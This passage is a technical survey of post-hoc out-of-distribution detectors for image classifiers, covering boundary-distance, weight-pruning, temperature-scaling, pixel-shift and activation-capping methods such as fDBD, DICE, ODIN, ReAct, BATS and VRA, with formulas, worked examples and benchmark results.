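Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, ask how far the features would have to move before the classifier chose another class. They expect familiar inputs to lie farther from the boundaries. For an input with predicted class p, the estimated distance to class c is

D_c(z) = |(w_p − w_c)ᵀz + b_p − b_c| / ‖w_p − w_c‖

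The numerator is the gap between two logits. To reach class c's region, the features would have to make c's logit larger than every other logit. Liu and Qin require only that it exceed the predicted class's logit, which makes the boundary a flat plane and gives a closed-form estimate of the distance. The estimate never exceeds the true distance, equals it for the nearest class, and was within 1.5% of it in their tests. Computing it added no measurable time to a classifier that takes 0.53 milliseconds per image, whereas finding the distance by repeated optimisation took 992 milliseconds. The formula uses only differences between weight rows, so any part that all the rows share cancels out.

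D_c needs no training data, but the full detector, fDBD, averages it over the other classes and divides by the distance from the training mean:

S(x) = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{c≠p} D_c(z) / ‖z − μ‖

In the small example, the average boundary distance is 0.85 for the familiar input and 3.02 for the unfamiliar one, which is the wrong order. Features far from the mean also tend to be far from the boundaries, and the unfamiliar input is 4.65 from μ, while the familiar one is 1.26 from it. fDBD divides by these distances, which gives 0.68 for the familiar input and 0.65 for the unfamiliar one, so it narrowly ranks the pair correctly. Dividing by the length of z instead would need no training data, but it gives 0.27 and 0.60, again in the wrong order.

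The mean also matters on real images. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, distance from μ was a poor score by itself, with AUROCs between 42% and 59%. But dividing the boundary distance by it raised the average AUROC from 86.5% to 89.3%, and the AUROC on Textures from 86.8% to 92.1%. Without that division, the boundary distance uses only the last layer's parameters, and it was hardly better than the energy score, an ordinary output score that reached 86.2% on the same images.

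### DICE

DICE ranks weights by their average contribution to the logits. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, average w_{c,i} z_i over the training set, and since the weight is the same for every image, the result is just

V_{c,i} = w_{c,i} μ_i

The k largest entries of V, across all classes, decide which weights stay. The energy score then uses the logits

f = (M ⊙ W)z + b

Here M is a matrix with 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight removed, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

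The small classifier has six nonzero weights, all equal to 1, so their size alone cannot determine which one to drop. If DICE keeps five, it drops the weight from the first feature to class A, because that feature has the lowest average. The unfamiliar input (5, 0, 0, 0) loses its only contribution, and its energy score falls from 5.01 to 1.10. The familiar input's score falls only from 4.41 to 3.55.

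Sun and Li's explanation is that an unfamiliar input erratically activates many normally unimportant features. If the features' contributions to a logit are independent, the logit's variance is the sum of theirs, so dropping some contributions must reduce it. But that holds whichever weights are dropped, and dropping them at random made detection much worse than leaving W unpruned, with an FPR95 of 76.3% against 58.4%. The benefit must therefore come from which weights DICE keeps. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the top logits of familiar and unfamiliar images grew at most pruning levels and shrank at none.

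Sun and Li's tests and the fDBD test used the same type of ResNet-50 and the same four sets of unfamiliar images (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), so their results can be compared.

| Score | Training average? | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 86.2 | 58.4 |
| Energy after dropping the smallest weights | No | 87.1 | 52.8 |
| DICE | Yes | 90.8 | 34.8 |
| Boundary distance | No | 86.5 | – |
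| fDBD | Yes | 89.3 | 51.2 |

The 18-point difference in FPR95 between the two kinds of pruning probably overstates how much the training average, μ, helps. Pruning by size keeps large negative weights, whereas DICE ranks contributions with their signs, so it discards negative weights first when features are never negative. Sun and Li credit the improvement to this, but the signs can be read from W without μ. Keeping only the largest positive weights would need no training data, and comparing that method with DICE would show how much μ contributes, but Sun and Li don't test it.

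The gain also depends on the test and the network. On the OpenOOD sets, Guglielmo and Masana found that DICE and plain energy performed about equally on ResNet-50, with AUROCs of 83.8% and 84.0%. On EfficientNet-B0, whose features can be negative, DICE fell to 43.3% while energy scored 76.8%. Positive and negative activations can cancel in μ on this network, so an important feature may have an average near zero. On ViT-B/16, DICE beat energy by about three points.

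### CADRef and the sign of each contribution

CADRef first subtracts the mean of the predicted class, and then splits the remaining deviations by whether they agree in sign with that class's weights:

r = z − μ_c

aligned: r_i w_{c,i} > 0; opposed: r_i w_{c,i} < 0

An aligned deviation raises the predicted class's logit above its usual level, and an opposed one lowers it. CADRef measures the size of each group separately and rescales the results using a confidence score from the logits. In the small example, the unfamiliar input has an aligned deviation of 2.8 in the first feature and an opposed deviation of 1.9 in the second. The familiar input's deviations are 0.1 and 0.2. Once r is known, the split requires only W, but computing r requires the class means.

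*GAFD-CC* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, objects that CADRef uses the weights of only one class. If one logit is large and the rest are nearly equal, CADRef may count the peak as evidence that the input is familiar. The unfamiliar input's logits of 5, 0 and 0 fit this pattern, but its deviations are far larger than the familiar input's. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the confidence score rescales those deviations. The objection is stronger against a score that uses one row of weights and makes no comparison with a class mean.

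### Anti-coherence

Anti-coherence is such a score. Kim and colleagues add up the contributions that raise the predicted class's logit, C⁺, and the sizes of those that lower it, C⁻, and take the share that lower it:

A(z) = C⁻ / (C⁺ + C⁻)

Unfamiliar inputs tend to have a larger share. Leaving out the bias, the logit f_c is C⁺ − C⁻, so the formula can also be written as

A(z) = ½ [1 − f_c / (C⁺ + C⁻)]

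Like pScore, Anti-coherence compares a logit with a measure of size, but it computes that measure from the input and W, without any training average.

The measure detects conflicting evidence but misses evidence that comes from too few features. In the small classifier, A is zero for both inputs because no weight or feature is negative. If A's row had −0.25 in place of its two zeros, the familiar input would have a share of 0.11 and the unfamiliar one would still have zero, which is the wrong order. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the share with r, a corrected version of SCALE's factor that is lower when a few features dominate. They multiply every feature by exp(r − λA) and then compute the energy score.

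Adding A raised the average AUROC on all ten ImageNet networks that Kim and colleagues tested. The gains were 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three networks whose features are never negative, and 1.3 to 5.8 points on the others. On ViT-B/16, FPR95 got worse by two points even though AUROC improved. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the full method scored 79.4%, below SCALE's 80.6%. The method needs no training data, but Kim and colleagues chose λ and one other setting on validation images that included outliers. For four of the ten networks, the best λ was the largest value they tried.

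Their comparison with detectors that use training averages gives these AUROCs over the five OpenOOD sets:

| Detector | Needs from training data | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-coherence with SCALE | Nothing | 90.7 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| fDBD | Overall mean | 86.0 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| NCI | Overall mean | 84.3 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
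| CADRef | Class means | 89.4 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Class means, covariance | 66.6 | 51.6 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 |

The table probably understates the full NCI method's performance. Its ResNet-50 figure for NCI matches the 84.4% that Liu and Qin report without the feature norm, and they report 88.6% with it.

On the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, the detectors that use class means lead the rest by about three points or more. Detectors that use only the overall mean do little or no better than those that use no training-feature statistics. We would expect this if weight rows are a poor substitute for class means on transformers, but it does not prove that they are. CADRef also beats NCI and fDBD on ResNet-50, where the rows should align better with the class means, and these detectors differ in more than the reference they use.

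## ODIN: sharpening confidence by temperature and a small change to the input

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the image slightly before scoring it, unlike almost every detector described so far. Its score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), computed with a modified softmax.

### The two steps

ODIN first divides every logit by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T)

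Training uses T = 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but never changes which class comes first.

The second step moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇_x log S measures how quickly the logarithm of the top probability changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. The detector runs the shifted image x̃ through the network and uses S(x̃; T) as its score. The label still comes from the original image, so classification accuracy doesn't change.

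Liang and colleagues adapted this step from adversarial examples, which use a similar shift to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the predicted class, so it doesn't need the correct label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical shift of ε = 0.0014 is about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

### What a high temperature does

Without the pixel shift, a very high temperature makes the score rank inputs by their top logit minus their mean logit, as LogitGap does with all classes included. To see why, let Δ_i be the gap between the top logit and logit i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_max/T) gives

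S(x; T) = 1 / Σ_i exp(−Δ_i/T)

When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ_i/T) is close to 1 − Δ_i/T. The K gaps add up to K(f_max − f̄), where f̄ is the mean logit, so

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / [K − K(f_max − f̄)/T] ≈ 1/K + (f_max − f̄)/(KT)

K and T are the same for every input, so only the top logit's lead over the mean affects the order.

This order can differ from MSP's.

| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1,000 | Top logit minus mean |
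|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.3347 | 4.03 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.3338 | 1.33 |

The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 2.8. At T = 1, a class that trails by 6 or 12 adds almost nothing to the sum, so MSP depends mostly on the classes closest to the top one. At a high temperature, every gap affects the score in proportion to its size.

Liang and colleagues argue that this suits familiar images. A picture of a dog may have nearly equal logits for dog and cat but much lower ones for car and truck. In their measurements, familiar images had a larger average gap than unfamiliar ones, and a larger average squared gap than unfamiliar images with the same average gap. The next term of the approximation lowers the score in proportion to the average squared gap, which penalises familiar images, but raising T shrinks this penalty. The benefit levelled off above a T of about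 100, and Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

Changing the temperature cannot correct the ranking in the worked example. The familiar input's logits are 4, 2 and 3, so its top logit exceeds the others by 2 and 1. The unfamiliar input's logits are 5, 0 and 0, so its top logit exceeds both others by 5. Because these gaps are larger, the unfamiliar input scores higher at every temperature.

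### Why the pixel shift should help familiar images more

Moving one pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient raises log S by about ε times the size of that gradient. Adding this up over all pixels gives

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖₁

The last factor, the gradient norm, is the sum of the absolute gradients, so the shift should help detection if familiar images tend to have larger gradient norms. Liang and colleagues found this pattern for most of their outlier sets with a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. It also held when they compared images with the same softmax score. Large shifts made detection worse because the approximation becomes inaccurate.

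The last layer alone cannot produce this difference at a high temperature. If the small classifier's four features were the input, the gradient for any input labelled A would be A's weight row minus the average row, divided by T, which is (2/3, 1/3, −2/3, −1/3)/T for both example inputs. The shift would raise the top logit's lead over the mean by 2ε in both cases, leaving the order of the two inputs unchanged. For images with the same predicted class, any difference must come from the earlier layers, whose response to a pixel depends on the rest of the image. Ordinary training does not guarantee that these layers respond more strongly to familiar images.

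Liang and colleagues used small patches cropped from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as one of their outlier sets. For these patches, the best input shift was zero on all three CIFAR-10 networks they tested. On all three CIFAR-100 networks, it was 0.0038, almost the largest value they tried. Whether the shift helps therefore depends on both the training set and the outliers.

### The 2017 results and how they were tuned

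For each outlier set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images to choose the settings. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 shifts from 0 to 0.004, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and tested it on the remaining images.

They also tested settings tuned on one set against the others, which lets us separate the effects of the two steps. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN use a temperature of 1,000 and no shift, so they show the effect of temperature alone. The last column below uses the settings tuned on cropped TinyImageNet. All figures are FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

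| Network | Outliers | MSP | Temperature alone | Temperature and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, cropped | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 |

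ODIN's best-known result is the drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on DenseNet, and temperature accounts for 28 of those 30 points. On the Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%, although it was the more accurate classifier, with a test error of 3.7% against DenseNet's 4.8%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice of tuning outliers appears not to matter. Their settings transfer fairly well, since every ODIN result in the table beats MSP. But the tuning sets were all either random noise or cropped or shrunken photographs from other datasets, so the results are little evidence about outliers that closely resemble the training images. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, even with settings tuned on those 20 classes.

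Zhang and colleagues later excluded the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN sets from their benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images make detection trivial. That criticism doesn't apply to the 4.3% result, which used cropped images.

ODIN also still measures the classifier's confidence, so Li and colleagues' objection to such measures applies to it. DenseNet correctly labelled up to 98.5% of the CIFAR-10 images in the top 80% of ODIN scores, but only about 82% of the rest. A low score may therefore mean that an image is familiar but hard to classify.

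### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues removed the need for outliers in tuning. They fixed T at 1,000 and used the rule described earlier to choose ε from six values between 0.0025 and 0.08, taking the value that maximises the score of familiar images. This relies on the same premise about gradients as before. The rule does not account for how much the shift raises the scores of unfamiliar images, and because zero is not among the six values, the shift is always applied.

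With an ordinary DenseNet, this version of ODIN beat MSP on all eight outlier sets for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five of the eight sets; on cropped TinyImageNet, for example, it was 88.2% against 92.1%. On resized TinyImageNet, its FPR95 was 48.1%, against 52.6% for MSP. ODIN tuned on outliers had reached 7.6% in an earlier test with the same type of network, so most of tuned ODIN's advantage over MSP on this set seems to have depended on the tuning.

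The full Generalized ODIN method also retrains the classifier. Hsu and colleagues start from the point that a softmax probability takes for granted that the input is familiar. Writing d_in for "the input is in-distribution", the classifier estimates

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

If an image has a 10% chance of being familiar and a 9% chance of being a familiar dog, the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. Because of the division, the confidence is high even though the image is probably unfamiliar.

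Generalized ODIN's quotient, h_i(x)/g(x), is modelled on this structure. The divisor g is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the features, in effect a learned temperature for each input. The detector can use the largest h_i as its score, without dividing by g. The best-performing version, which uses the cosine between the features and a learned vector for each class, had an FPR95 of 4.2% on resized TinyImageNet. Retraining lowered DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9%.

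Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure encourages the intended split but does not guarantee it. The training loss depends only on the quotient, which stays the same if both h and g are halved. The training images are also all familiar, so they provide no direct evidence of what g should be for an unfamiliar image.

Another of their tests separates new classes from new styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from half the classes of DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles. Neither version of ODIN used outliers for tuning. The figures are AUROC scores.

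| Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Familiar classes, sketches | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| New classes, sketches | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Familiar classes, quick drawings | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

Both versions performed better than MSP when the style changed, but worse when only the classes were new. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect new classes, because the detector would reject many sketches of familiar objects while missing photographs of unfamiliar ones.

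### ODIN in later benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern. They tuned ODIN on validation outliers whose classes did not overlap with those in the test. One of their datasets is ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Their comparison also includes TempScale, which uses a temperature but no pixel shift. TempScale comes from work on calibration, where the temperature is meant to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. The figures are AUROC.

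| Training set | MSP, near | TempScale, near | ODIN, near | MSP, far | TempScale, far | ODIN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

ODIN is worse than MSP on near-OOD images for all four training sets, but better on far-OOD images for three of them. TempScale beats MSP in every column, though often by less than a point. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images, ODIN and the energy score both reach 89.5%, but the energy score needs no pixel shift.

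The shift is probably responsible for most of ODIN's loss on CIFAR-10. The maximum logit, which should behave much like a high temperature when the mean logit varies little, scored 87.5% on the near-OOD images, close to MSP. Tuning could not remove the shift. According to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the benchmark's standard settings offer only two values of ε, 0.0014 and 0.0028, whereas the original search included zero.

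Generalized ODIN did better on CIFAR-10, scoring 89.1% on near-OOD images and 95.5% on far-OOD ones. On ImageNet-1K it scored 70.8% and 85.5%, so retraining did worse than MSP on near-OOD images and almost the same on far-OOD ones.

ODIN is still a common baseline, often with fixed settings. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, use T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 because choosing ε would require labelled outliers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses an ε of 0.002 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Fixed values avoid using information about the test outliers, but they may understate ODIN's performance, since the best ε values in the original experiments ranged from 0 to 0.0038.

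*VMF-GOS* (2026) applies ODIN's pixel shift before computing an energy score. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* proposes i-ODIN, which shifts only the pixels with the largest gradients. By the approximation above, this adds only the largest terms of the gradient norm to the score, so it keeps most of the increase if a few pixels account for most of the norm. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) found that some of their best detector combinations included ODIN alongside ReAct or ASH.

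### A different temperature for each input

A fixed temperature treats every input alike. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, calculate a separate temperature for each image from the network's intermediate layers, without retraining. For each layer l, their method, adaptive temperature scaling, takes the average activation after replacing negative values with zero. It then finds F_l, the share of training images whose average is no higher, and computes

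p_l = 2 min(F_l, 1 − F_l)

T(x) = −2 Σ_l log p_l

A small p_l means that the layer's average activation is unusually high or low, which raises the temperature and flattens the probabilities.

This can correct the ranking in the small example. If the familiar input has p-values of 0.5 and 0.4 at two earlier layers, its temperature is 3.2. If the unfamiliar input has p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, its temperature is 17.0. MSP then falls from 0.67 to 0.44 for the familiar input and from 0.99 to 0.40 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input now scores higher.

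On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the method reduced MSP's average FPR95 over eight outlier sets from 78.5% to 31.2%, and ODIN's from 54.3% to 36.7%. MSP then did better than ODIN, which suggests that the pixel shift no longer helped on this network. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the gains were smaller, from 66.5% to 42.7% for MSP and from 49.7% to 40.8% for ODIN, which remained slightly better.

The method works less well when unfamiliar images produce ordinary activations in the intermediate layers. On Places365 scenes, it lowered the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 75.3% to 71.1% for MSP and from 73.3% to 64.0% for ODIN. The method has no settings to tune on outliers, but unlike ODIN, it must process the training images to record their activations.

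### The cost of the gradient

MSP needs one forward pass. ODIN needs a forward pass to find the predicted class, a backward pass to compute the gradient for every pixel, and another forward pass for the shifted image. A backward pass that computes only the input's gradient takes roughly as long as a forward pass, so ODIN takes about three times as long as MSP. It also uses more memory, because the backward pass needs activations from the earlier layers. Adaptive temperature scaling avoids the backward pass, and in Krumpl and colleagues' tests it added 5% to 12% to the running time.

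The pixel shift also requires the model's gradients, so it cannot be used on a classifier whose interface returns only probabilities. Temperature scaling still works if the interface returns every class's probability with enough decimal places. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so a user can divide these logarithms by T and apply the softmax again.

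## ReAct and other methods that pull features towards the training range

ODIN changes the image, and the change reaches the features only after passing through the whole network. ReAct, short for rectified activations, changes the features directly. It replaces any feature above a cap c with c and leaves the others alone:

z̄_i = min(z_i, c)

Sun and colleagues then compute the logits, and by default the energy score, from the capped features. They use the same cap, c, for all features and set it at a percentile of the activations that in-distribution images produce. With the 90th percentile, 90% of those activations are below c. The variant ReAct\* instead sets the cap using only the current input.

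In the small classifier, a cap of 2.5 turns the unfamiliar input (5, 0, 0, 0) into (2.5, 0, 0, 0), and its energy score falls from 5.01 to 2.65. The familiar input (2, 2, 1, 1) has no feature above 2.5 and keeps its score of 4.41, so it now correctly scores higher than the unfamiliar input. Any cap below about 4.38 would also correct the ranking.

The correction depends on the score used. The cap lowers the unfamiliar input's MSP only from 0.987 to 0.859, which is still above the familiar input's 0.665. The correction also depends on the unfamiliar input having an unusually large feature. The same cap does not change an input with features (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), which has an energy score of 5.09.

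### The argument from skewed activations

Sun and colleagues averaged each feature of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, first over ImageNet images and then over iNaturalist plant photographs. The averages were nearly equal across features for ImageNet but varied widely for iNaturalist, where some were very high. They therefore assume in their analysis that OOD activations vary more than ID activations and are skewed towards high values.

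They model an ID feature as a rectified Gaussian, meaning a draw from a normal distribution with every negative value replaced by zero. An OOD feature follows a lopsided version, whose upper half is stretched by a factor of 1 − ε, with ε negative. If μ is the centre of the distribution and σ its spread, the cap lowers the average feature by

E[z − z̄] = (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)σφ(t) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(t))], where t = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

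Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and ε = 0 gives the ID case. The whole expression is the average amount by which a feature exceeds the cap. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values that Sun and colleagues use for their plot, it gives these reductions:

| | Symmetric (ε = 0) | Skewed high (ε = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.137 |
| σ = 1 | 0.198 | 0.481 |

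The cap lowers features more when their distribution has a wider spread or a longer upper tail, so under these premises it lowers OOD features more than ID features.

The step from lower features to lower logits is weaker, because Sun and colleagues have to assume that each class's weights add up to a positive number. They treat this assumption as harmless because adding a constant to every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes the energy score by that constant times the sum of the features. Adding 1 to every weight of the small classifier raises the energy score to 10.41 for the familiar input and 10.01 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input scores higher even before any capping. Sun and colleagues report that adding a constant improved detection in practice, and the feature sum may explain some of that improvement. Their main experiments don't need the assumption.

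A wider gap between the averages doesn't guarantee better detection either. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that multiplying every feature by a large number also widens the gap, without separating the two groups any better.

The iNaturalist plot may also overstate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Photographs of plants resemble one another and should activate many of the same features, while the differences between ImageNet's thousand classes average out. A plot of only ImageNet's dog images might also look uneven.

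### Results and the choice of cap

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The improvement was largest on iNaturalist and SUN, at about 35 points each, and smallest on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 47.3%. The cap matters a great deal:

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
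| No cap | – | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Capping features at the 65th percentile already makes detection much worse than using no cap. At the 10th percentile, almost every active feature has the same value, and the classifier gets about one image in eighty right. Taking the label from the original features avoids the loss of accuracy, but not the loss of detection.

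Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of Gaussian noise instead of real outliers. They drew each pixel from a standard normal distribution and took the percentile with the lowest FPR95 on these images, which was the 90th. The table shows that this was also the best percentile for the four test sets. The choice may have transferred so well because the noise images produced high, uneven activations much like those of the real outliers. Noise would be a poorer guide to outliers that don't produce such activations.

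The gain was smaller with other scores. ReAct reduced FPR95 from 67.0% to 58.3% for MSP and from 56.5% to 44.1% for ODIN. MSP probably gains less because it does not depend on the overall level of the logits, and one effect of the cap is to lower that level.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the energy score's FPR95 fell from 71.9% to 59.6%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%, and on one test set, cropped LSUN scenes, it rose from 10.2% to 17.0%. Results also vary by model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a cap at the 90th percentile worsened the average result of all nine scores they combined it with, on both of their architectures.

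### Does batch normalisation cause the spikes?

Sun and colleagues suggest that the high activations come from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel of a layer using a mean and variance recorded during training. Those statistics don't fit unfamiliar images, so the rescaled values may be far too high. To test this, they normalised batches of OOD images with the batches' own statistics. The uneven activations disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for plain energy.

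This test is imperfect because the familiar and unfamiliar images pass through differently normalised networks, and that difference alone could separate their scores. ReAct also helped two networks trained with other kinds of normalisation, reducing FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% in one and from 50.3% to 26.8% in the other, which suggests that batch normalisation isn't the only cause. But *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reports that on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ReAct did worse than plain energy whether or not the network used batch normalisation.

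### BATS: a typical range for each feature

Batch normalisation can also supply the limits. For each channel, the layer stores a learned shift μ and scale σ, which are the mean and standard deviation of its output on the training data. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses them to define a typical range from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, and moves any value outside it to the nearest end. The method, called BATS, needs no pass over the training images because the model already stores μ and σ, but it only works on models with batch normalisation layers.

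The lower limit often has no effect on the final feature, because a ReLU usually follows the normalisation and makes any lower limit below zero redundant. Zhu and colleagues give the final range as 0 to μ + λσ in their analysis. In that case, BATS is ReAct with a separate cap for each feature.

They explain why it works differently, though, arguing that a classifier sees extreme activations too rarely in training to handle them well, even when they come from familiar images. These activations spread out the scores of familiar images, which makes the threshold harder to place. Truncation reduces the spread but introduces some distortion. For a normally distributed feature, λ = 1 cuts the variance to 52% of its original value and lowers the average final feature by 0.08σ. With λ = 2, the variance is still 92% of the original and the average barely changes.

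The formula for that drop in the average is Sun and colleagues' formula for ID features, with c = μ + λσ. Sun and colleagues want the drop to be larger for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat it as a drawback and attribute the benefit to the reduced variance.

In the BATS paper's tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, BATS had an average FPR95 of 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for ReAct and 58.2% for energy. Much of the improvement over ReAct came from the Textures dataset, where FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 38.9%. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the figures were 52.7% for BATS and 58.1% for ReAct.

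Both methods work best on the last of ResNet-50's four blocks. Zhu and colleagues found that truncating the first block barely changed FPR95, while truncating all four reduced it to 26.1%, only a point better than truncating the last block alone. ReAct did far more harm in the early layers, and capping features after the first block raised FPR95 to 84.8%. A single cap for all features probably suits early layers badly, though the two tests also differ in how strongly they truncate.

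### VRA: lowering both ends

Xu and colleagues asked which function g would be best if ReAct's aim is to widen the gap between average ID and OOD features. They look for the g that minimises

E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

The first term penalises large changes to familiar features, and the second rewards a wider gap. (This λ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the one in BATS.) Minimising the expression separately at each value of z gives

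g\*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

where p_in and p_out are the densities of that value among ID and OOD features. If a value is twice as common among OOD features, the function lowers it by λ. If it is half as common, the function raises it by λ/2.

Nobody knows p_out in advance, so Xu and colleagues estimated it from several outlier sets to see the general shape. For ImageNet, the function lowered very high activations, as ReAct does, but also very low ones, and it raised those in the middle. VRA imitates this with two thresholds:

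- below α, the feature becomes 0
- between α and β, it stays as it is
- above β, it becomes β

A second version, VRA+, also adds a constant to features that fall between the two thresholds. The thresholds are quantiles of each feature's ID activations. On CIFAR-100, these per-feature thresholds gave an FPR95 of 47.1%, compared with 56.4% when every feature used the same two thresholds.

*Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which applies such detectors to radio signals, describes VRA and related methods as more principled than rules found by trial and error. This is true of the shape of the function VRA applies to features, but its quantiles and added constant still come from a search on noise images, as ReAct's percentile does.

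On the ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 31.4% with ReAct, 25.5% with VRA and 23.3% with VRA+. VRA's average would be worse than ReAct's without Textures, where VRA reduced FPR95 from 47.3% to 21.5%. On the scenery of SUN and Places, VRA was three to four points worse than ReAct, while VRA+ roughly matched it.

Xu and colleagues also computed g\* from the real ID and OOD data. FPR95 fell to 3.5% when they used all the data and to 13.1% when they used a random 1%. The first figure is too optimistic because the function is fitted to the same images it then separates. The second suggests that a better-shaped function could improve detection substantially if its designer knew which outliers to expect.

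Zhao and colleagues reach a similar shape with a method that accounts for the last-layer weights. They divide the range of feature values into 100 intervals, each with its own multiplier, and choose the multipliers that most widen the gap in average maximum logit between in-distribution inputs and outliers. They hold the overall size of the multipliers fixed so that rescaling alone can't widen the gap. With iNaturalist as the outliers, the result resembles both ReAct and VRA, except that it reverses the sign of low features where VRA sets them to zero.

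Zhao and colleagues then drop the outliers from the calculation, which makes each interval's multiplier proportional to its average contribution to the maximum logit on familiar images. Very high activations are rare, so they contribute little in total and get small multipliers. Zhao and colleagues argue that dropping the outliers changes the best multipliers little, because outliers resembling the training data have a similar pattern of contributions and very different outliers have small contributions. The argument would fail for outliers with large contributions in unusual intervals, which is close to what ReAct assumes. However, the multipliers computed with and without iNaturalist were similar.

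### Ranked Activation Shift

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), introduced by Guglielmo and Masana in 2026, has no cap or threshold to choose. It first sorts the features of each training image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists into a profile, m, where m_1 is the average largest feature, m_2 the average second largest, and so on. A modest sample of images is enough to compute m.

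For a new input, the method finds which feature is largest and gives it the value m_1, gives the second largest m_2, and continues down the list:

z̄_π(j) = m_j, where π(j) is the position of the j-th largest feature

Every input ends up with the same set of feature values, and only their arrangement differs. Two inputs whose features rank in the same order get the same logits, even if the original values were very different.

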